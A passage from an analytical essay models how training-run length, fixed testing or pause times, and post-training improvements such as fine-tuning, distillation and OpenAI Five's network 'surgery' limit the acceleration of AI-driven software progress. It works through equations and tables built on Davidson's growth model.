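Moving data has a small effect because the chips lose efficiency gradually. The minimum time per update has a larger effect. On the cautious assumption, the length of the shortest possible run falls with the square root of the computation, so halving the time requires cutting the computation to a quarter. The value in the last row is higher because the usable batch shrinks faster as the run gets smaller.

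Even 10.8 is finite, so progress would still accelerate. For Davidson's starting run, the minimum time per update would become the main limit only once training took a few hours.

Better software can also loosen these limits. The critical batch size is close to zero when training begins and then rises, so *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) tested a schedule that starts with small batches and enlarges them. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached slightly better performance with 43% fewer updates. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon, a newer method for calculating updates, has a critical batch size at least as large as the standard method's.

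### Training repeatedly on the same data

A shortage of data could make the number of updates a problem much sooner. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that models trained many times on the same text performed best with unusually small batches, probably because the randomness of small batches makes a model less likely to memorise the text. Training on the same amount of text in smaller batches takes many more updates.

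Min extrapolated the results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text, and calls the extrapolation illustrative. The best result would require 214 passes through the text and 340 million updates, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. In a simulation, eight times as many chips cut the time by a factor of 3.75, to about six years, and adding more didn't help. At this rate, each halving of the time requires about 1.6 doublings of computing power, which would put m at about 2.4.

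Developers would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model rather than wait 22 years. Min also found that changes such as rearranging the documents before each pass removed about 40% of the penalty for using large batches with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each round of attempts takes time because the model writes its answers one token at a time and may have to wait for other programs.

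*SortedRL* (2026) reports that a training round takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In small academic runs described in *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), 50 to 100 updates took 14 to 50 hours, or 13 to 30 minutes per update.

Tasks that require many actions take longer. *VSearcher* (2026) trains a model to search the web and allows up to two and a half hours per attempt. *KLong* (2026) trains models on tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which it describes as too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts with a short time limit, stops unfinished attempts and extends the limit in stages.

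The table shows how long training would take if every update had to wait for a full round of attempts.

| Length of one round | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| 2.5 hours | 10 days | 104 days |
| 12 hours | 50 days | 500 days |

Developers can reduce the waiting by letting a model learn from attempts that a slightly older version began. Larger batches may also help. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that on fixed hardware, the time a model takes to generate attempts can grow more slowly than the number of attempts. But running more attempts at once doesn't make a 12-hour task finish sooner.

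This matters for a software intelligence explosion because the AIs have to become better at AI research, which includes running experiments. More efficient software would shorten many of those experiments too. The remaining waiting time raises m. The next table assumes that some part of the original training run never gets shorter.

| Part of the run that never gets shorter | m for the first halving | m for the second | m for the third |
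|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.9 | Impossible |
| 30% | 2.7 | Impossible | Impossible |

If 20 days of a 100-day run are fixed, for example, the other 80 must shrink to 30 to halve the run once and to five to halve it again. A third halving would bring the total to 12.5 days, less than the fixed part alone. Unlike the limits on chips, a fixed waiting time eventually makes further halving impossible, no matter how much efficiency is sacrificed.

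### When training always takes three months

If a cycle consists of nine months of software work and three of training, making the software work twice as fast shortens it only from 12 months to 7.5. Doubling the overall pace requires software work to be three times as fast, which takes about eight software doublings if N is 5. The overall pace can at most quadruple, because training still takes three months.

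That calculation assumes every new model brings the same improvement and that research stops during training. If research continues and developers start another run before the first finishes, each new model can include more improvements than the last, even if every run takes three months.

The following derivation is not in either Forethought paper. It extends their growth model to overlapping runs of fixed duration T, with new runs starting all the time and each receiving the same amount of computation. Let n(t) be the number of software doublings the AIs have found by month t, with an initial pace of one a month:

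pace = 2^(p · n(t − T) − (p/r) · n(t))

The first term in the exponent is the benefit of a better AI workforce. It uses n(t − T) because the newest finished model contains only the software that existed when its training began. The second term is the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which depends on everything the AIs have found so far.

After many doublings, both terms are large. The pace is 2 raised to the difference between them, so it can be moderate only if they nearly cancel. Setting them equal gives n(t) ≈ r · n(t − T), which means that the total number of doublings is multiplied by r during each training run. A quantity that grows this way increases at a rate proportional to itself:

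pace ≈ (ln r / T) · n

The pace therefore keeps rising, but only in proportion to the number of doublings so far. To double the pace again, the AIs have to double that number.

A numerical solution confirms the pattern for three-month training runs, with r = 3 and p = 0.3, so N = 5.

| Pace, relative to the start | Software doublings by then | Doublings since the previous row | Months since full automation |
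|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 40 | 16 | 17.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 28 | 19.7 |
| 32 | 116 | 48 | 21.8 |
| 64 | 206 | 90 | 23.8 |

The approximate formula becomes accurate slowly. After 68 doublings, it gives a pace of 25, while the numerical solution gives 16. After 206 doublings, the two values are 75 and 64.

During the first three months, progress slows by 17%, because ideas get harder to find while the same AIs do the research. Progress then takes 12 software doublings to reach twice its initial pace, compared with five without retraining. After 24 doublings, it is four times as fast as at the start, compared with 28 times without retraining. This matches the slower kind of acceleration that Ord described, in which software never becomes infinitely good in a finite time.

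In this example, the pace of progress would rise between fourfold and 15-fold before software reached Davidson and Houlden's ceiling of 24 to 64 doublings, if we ignore the slowdown near that ceiling. A fixed training time therefore prevents the most extreme acceleration but still allows a large one.

### Training times and release dates

Developers have been making their training runs longer. Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Among notable AI models of all kinds, it had grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. If the faster trend had continued after March 2025, runs that took three months then would now take about five.

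This trend fits Davidson's 100-day simulation better than the N + 1 rule, which relies on runs getting shorter in advance. But most of the data come from a period when AI contributed little to research, so they don't show how developers would react if progress became much faster.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, probably around 2027. A developer who starts a run earlier gets more days of computation, but has to use older algorithms and chips. If these improve at a steady exponential rate g, the value of a run that lasts L years and ends on a given date is proportional to L · e^(−gL), which is highest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. With those figures, the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate.

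Davidson assumes that developers will shorten training runs as software progress speeds up, and they have an economic reason to do so. If hardware stays constant and algorithms improve threefold a year, the longest worthwhile run is about 11 months. That limit halves each time the pace of software progress doubles, so at ten times the pace it is about a month.

It is less clear whether developers choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested Epoch AI's theory against the training times of past models. Those times were consistent with all but the shortest of the theory's upper limits, but they didn't support its account of how researchers decide how long to train.

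Training time also differs from the interval between releases. The interval of one to two years that Davidson estimated for early 2025 includes research, data preparation, testing and commercial decisions as well as training. A shorter interval needn't mean faster training, since a developer can release several versions of one pretrained model or train successive models at the same time. In the growth model, the date when a company's own AI researchers start using the new model matters more than the date when training ends or the model is released. They may start using it well before the public can.

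### Testing and pauses

Testing and safety review can delay that day too. How they affect acceleration depends on whether they speed up along with the rest of AI research.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers obstacles that slow every stage of progress by the same proportion. Suppose four stages would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Each stage is still half as long as the one before, so the number of software doublings needed for progress to speed up doesn't change.

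With a test that always takes a month, the stages instead take nine, five, three and two months, and later ones approach one month but never fall below it. Suppose the cycle has nine months of software work, three months of training and one month of testing, with no overlap. If doubling the pace would take 7.3 software doublings without the test, the first doubling now takes 8.2, the second 9.3 and the third 13.4. A fourth is impossible because the whole cycle would have to be shorter than the test.

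AIs could speed up some of the work of testing a new model by writing tests and checking the results. They can do less to shorten a trial of the model's behavior over several weeks, or a review by people outside the company. Tests needed only for public release needn't slow the feedback loop if the company lets the new model do research in the meantime. But a model that does AI research inside a company can also cause harm there, which is a reason to test it before internal use.

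If training and testing can overlap with research, a test of fixed length has the same effect in the equation above as a longer training run. Adding a month to a three-month delay eventually lowers the pace by a quarter at any given number of software doublings.

Pauses are less predictable. Some developers paused training for safety reasons in August and September 2026. A single pause of all AI research delays later progress by the length of the pause, but doesn't change how many software doublings it takes for the pace to double. The amount of progress lost depends on when the pause happens. A two-week pause loses about half a software doubling if software doubles every month, and almost five if it doubles every three days.

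If a pause stops only training, the AIs can keep looking for better software, and the next model will include what they find. Repeated pauses would matter more, because if the company had to wait two weeks before using each new model, the delay could not fall below two weeks, just as with a fixed test. If people wait until they are confident in new safeguards, the length of the pause depends on how quickly they can establish that the model is safe, which may take longer as models become more capable.

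## Improving a model without training it from scratch

Davidson's N + 1 rule assumes that every software gain has to wait for a new model. But in his retraining note for Forethought, he lists better prompting, tool use and quantisation, and perhaps fine-tuning, as changes that could take effect almost at once. If they are large enough, a developer doesn't have to halve the length of the training run each time the pace of progress doubles. That lowers m, the number of software doublings used to shorten training.

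### Ways to improve a trained model

The waiting times in the table are rough orders of magnitude for a developer with a large data centre.

| Method | What the developer changes | Wait before the AIs benefit | What it cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and tools | Instructions, and the programs around the model | Hours to days | Abilities the model has no basis for |
| Faster inference | The code that runs the model on the chips | Days to weeks | A more capable model |
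| Quantisation | The precision of the model's internal numbers | Hours to days | More than a few halvings of cost |
| Distillation | A smaller model learns to imitate a larger one | Days to weeks | Abilities well beyond the larger model's |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model's internal numbers, using selected tasks | Days to weeks, or longer for long tasks | Equal gains on every kind of task |
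| Continued pretraining | The same numbers, using more general text | Weeks to months | A quick gain for a model that has already trained for months |
| Growing a new model from an old one | The model's size or structure | Weeks | A start free of the old model's flaws |

Prompting and tools can let a model keep notes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that letting a model write its memories in a scratchpad has worked far better than people expected two years earlier. AIs doing research could use such notes to share the results of failed experiments the same day, without any training.

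Developers can also speed up inference quickly. Brockman recalls that when ChatGPT's popularity overwhelmed OpenAI's servers in late 2022, staff moved more efficient code that the research side already had into the public service. But fixed hardware limits such gains. If the chips already do useful work 40% of the time, perfect code could make them at most 2.5 times as productive.

Quantisation has a similar limit. A developer can halve the precision of 16-bit numbers only four times before reaching a single bit, and accuracy usually suffers long before that. Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought lists other savings, such as removing unneeded parameters, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and storing intermediate results for agents that reread the same text. These changes let a developer run more copies of a model but don't make each copy more capable. With p at 0.3, twice as many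 copies raise the pace of research by only 23%.

Developers can combine distillation with further training. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* considers how OpenAI might reuse GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025. OpenAI could give it more post-training (any training after pretraining), or distil it into a smaller model and spend most of the budget on post-training the smaller model. Either way, the new model would keep much of what GPT-4.5 learned from training OpenAI had already paid for.

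### The size of the gains

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such methods by their "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that a developer would otherwise have needed five times as much training computation to get the same result. Most of the methods they reviewed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. At that rate, fine-tuning a model that took 100 days to train would take less than a day on the same chips.

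However, some methods use much more computation per answer, so fixed hardware can run fewer copies of the model. The last column below estimates the net effect. It counts each doubling of equivalent training computation as one and a half software doublings, the earlier estimate for gains in capability, and subtracts one for each doubling of computation per answer.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost | Net software doublings |
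|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 | Unchanged | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | Unchanged | 5.0 |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | 10 times | 1.4 |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 | About 80 times | −1.3 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 | 200 times | −0.6 |

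The negative numbers mean that AIs using the method for everything would get less research done, though it could still be worthwhile for a few difficult problems. The positive numbers overstate the benefit to AI research, because each gain comes from particular tests, such as maths or factual questions. Davidson and colleagues also say it is unclear how much the methods would help in combination, so the gains can't simply be added together.

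Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training methods reduced the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

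At the same conversion rate, a tenfold gain equals about five software doublings. On Davidson's central estimate, that is enough to double the pace of progress once. But reasoning models write more text for each answer, and if they wrote ten times as much, the net gain would be less than two doublings. Epoch AI warns that its tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests.

### OpenAI Five

A much older example of repeatedly altering the same model is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI began training in 2018 to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team changed the training process, the neural network or the game environment about every two weeks. Restarting training after each change would have been far too slow, so the team modified the trained network and continued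 training it, a method they called "surgery".

To enlarge a layer of the network, for example, the OpenAI Five team gave the new units random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero, so the larger network at first behaved exactly like the old one. Further training then put the new units to use. During the project, the team doubled the size of the network's main memory component, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. They also switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019.

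The team then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Computation for updating the network | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10^15 operations per second.)

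Rerun became much stronger than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computation, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it. This gap is the clearest disadvantage of never starting again, because OpenAI Five had levelled off and more training was no longer closing it.

Comparing the computation used by the two runs is less fair, because OpenAI Five's ten months included finding the design that Rerun depended on. By Berner and colleagues' simple estimate, training from scratch after each of 20 surgeries would have taken 40 months. They instead did ten months of training with surgery, followed by a two-month run from scratch, which took about 12 months of training time in total and produced the best player.

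Surgery had other drawbacks. OpenAI Five trained for only 180 days of those ten months because the team sometimes had to restart or undo changes. The team's tools also couldn't easily remove parts of the network. One leftover set of 128 numbers served no useful purpose. When a team member replaced them all with zeros, the system won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

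Training from scratch also caused a problem. Rerun played worse because of one item in the game, which enemies can pick up when its owner dies. OpenAI Five had learned without trouble when the team introduced the same item late in training. Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of the changes mattered.

OpenAI Five was tiny by modern standards and learned only by playing a game, so the fivefold difference may not carry over to language models. But it suggests that a sensible policy during a software intelligence explosion would be to keep improving the existing model and retrain from scratch only when its accumulated flaws become a serious problem.

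### Counts with m below 1

Suppose the gains that don't require a full training run are large enough that training has to shorten by only a factor of √2 each time the pace of progress doubles, rather than the factor of 2 that Davidson assumes. That is half as much shortening on a logarithmic scale, so it takes half as many software doublings. If halving the training time takes one doubling, as in his note, m falls from 1 to 0.5. If it takes 1.5 doublings, as in the earlier correction, m falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

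The table shows the results of the two earlier formulas for N = 5 and p = 0.3. The second formula accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Change in the training run when the pace doubles | m | N + m | N(1 + pm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, at a cost of 1.5 doublings | 1.5 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| Halves, at a cost of one doubling | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Shrinks by √2, at 1.5 doublings per halving | 0.75 | 5.75 | 6.1 |
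| Shrinks by √2, at one doubling per halving | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Stays the same, because no gain has to wait | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An m of 0.5 becomes harder to maintain as progress speeds up. If software doubles once a month and a training run lasts 100 days, the AIs find about 3.3 software doublings during each run. Halving the run whenever the pace doubles keeps that number constant. If the run shrinks by only a factor of √2 each time, the number rises to 4.7 after the pace has doubled once and 13 after it has doubled four times. To stop the backlog from growing, any doublings beyond the original 3.3 have to reach the AIs without a full run.

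| Pace, relative to the start | Share of gains that must avoid the full run, if it shrinks by √2 each time | Share if it never shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 65% | 88% |
| 16 | 75% | 94% |

Davidson and Houlden roughly adjust r from 2.8 to 4 to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which implies that about 30% of software gains come from such methods. At that share, m could stay at 0.5 for roughly one doubling of the pace. The AIs could raise the share by concentrating on methods that avoid retraining, but they would then pass over better ideas that need a new model.

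The earlier equation for overlapping training runs of fixed length can include these immediate gains. If f is the share of gains that take effect at once, it becomes:

pace = 2^(p · [f · n(t) + (1 − f) · n(t − T)] − (p/r) · n(t))

As before, n is the number of software doublings found so far and T is the length of a run. The next table gives numerical solutions for three-month runs, with r = 3, p = 0.3 and an initial pace of one doubling a month.

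| Pace, relative to the start | Every gain waits | 30% take effect at once | 50% take effect at once | No gain waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 doublings (10.3 months) | 10 (8.0 months) | 8.5 (6.6 months) | 5 (3.6 months) |
| 4 | 24 doublings (14.3 months) | 19 (11.2 months) | 16 (9.3 months) | 10 (5.4 months) |
| 8 | 40 doublings (17.3 months) | 31 (13.3 months) | 25 (10.9 months) | 15 (6.3 months) |

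A 30% share removes only about a third of the delay that three-month runs cause. If the share, f, is above 1/r, the immediate gains alone increase the AI workforce faster than ideas become harder to find, so progress would keep accelerating even if no new model arrived. When r is 3, this threshold is one third, just above the share that Davidson and Houlden's numbers imply.

### Whether gains on one model run out

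All these calculations assume that f stays constant while developers keep improving the same base model (the model that pretraining produces). If the gains run out, as Davidson and Houlden think they might, post-training would only postpone the next full training run.

Research on reinforcement learning gives some support to this objection. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models a fixed base model's performance as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

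R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after C units of training, R₀ is the score beforehand and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of training that raises the score halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80%, C_mid is 100 and B is 1.

| Units of reinforcement learning | Score | Points gained from the last doubling |
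|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 200 | 60% | 10 |
| 400 | 68% | 8 |
| 800 | 73% | 5 |
| 1,600 | 76% | 3 |

A developer who stopped at 200 units would see steady gains and no sign of the ceiling, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears far beyond the amount of training that most researchers can afford. A formula with no ceiling, in which every doubling of training adds the same number of points, fitted the paper's data about as well as one with a ceiling. Both predicted maths results reliably up to twice the computation used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to AI research.

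If there is a ceiling, it seems to depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning, and that this relationship grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. The ceiling was also higher for models that predicted text better, but the paper could estimate it only for its smallest models, which had 20 million parameters.

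However, pretraining doesn't entirely determine the ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that one training method can improve a model more slowly than another and still reach a higher final score. So AI researchers could raise the ceiling by inventing better training methods, without replacing the base model.

Costs may force developers to return to full training runs before any ceiling does. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget would match that budget after eight months, and further increases would cost as much as a large pretraining run. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this growth probably couldn't continue for much more than a year, and it expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs.

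OpenAI's releases fit both sides of the argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, the company released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 before it introduced a fully retrained base model in April 2026. That would mean five releases without a full training run before OpenAI did one, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail to confirm this. A commenter on *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* guesses that GPT-5.2 already used newly pretrained weights and that GPT-5.4 added more reinforcement learning to them.

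OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs in a single run for the first time for this model, but he wouldn't say whether it was newly pretrained. Either way, OpenAI was still doing very large runs.

A full run may also make post-training more productive again, since Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. If better base models and better post-training depend on each other in this way, f might fall between full runs and recover after each one. This evidence makes an m of about 0.5 plausible for a short period, but not an m of zero throughout an explosion.

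### Research during a training run

Research can continue while a model trains. In the earlier example, with 12 months of research and three months of training, this overlap lets the developer introduce a new model every 12 months instead of every 15.

Overlap doesn't shorten the wait for an idea that needs a full run. Suppose a developer trains one model after another, and each run lasts 100 days. An idea that arrives just before a run begins takes 100 days to reach the AI workforce, but one that arrives just afterwards has to wait for both the current run and the next one to finish, which takes almost 200 days. The average wait is 150 days.

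If software doubles once a month and every gain needs a full training run, the AIs doing the research are on average five doublings behind the best software they have found. With p at 0.3, they make progress at about 35% of the pace they would if they were already using those five doublings.

Starting runs more often helps a little. The developer could split the chips between two 100-day runs and start a new one every 50 days, which would reduce the average wait to 125 days. But each model would receive half as much computation, and the wait could never fall below 100 days. To get below 100 days, the developer has to shorten the runs or add new ideas to a run already in progress, as OpenAI did with surgery. An idea that arrives on day 50 could then make the current run more efficient, but only in its second half.
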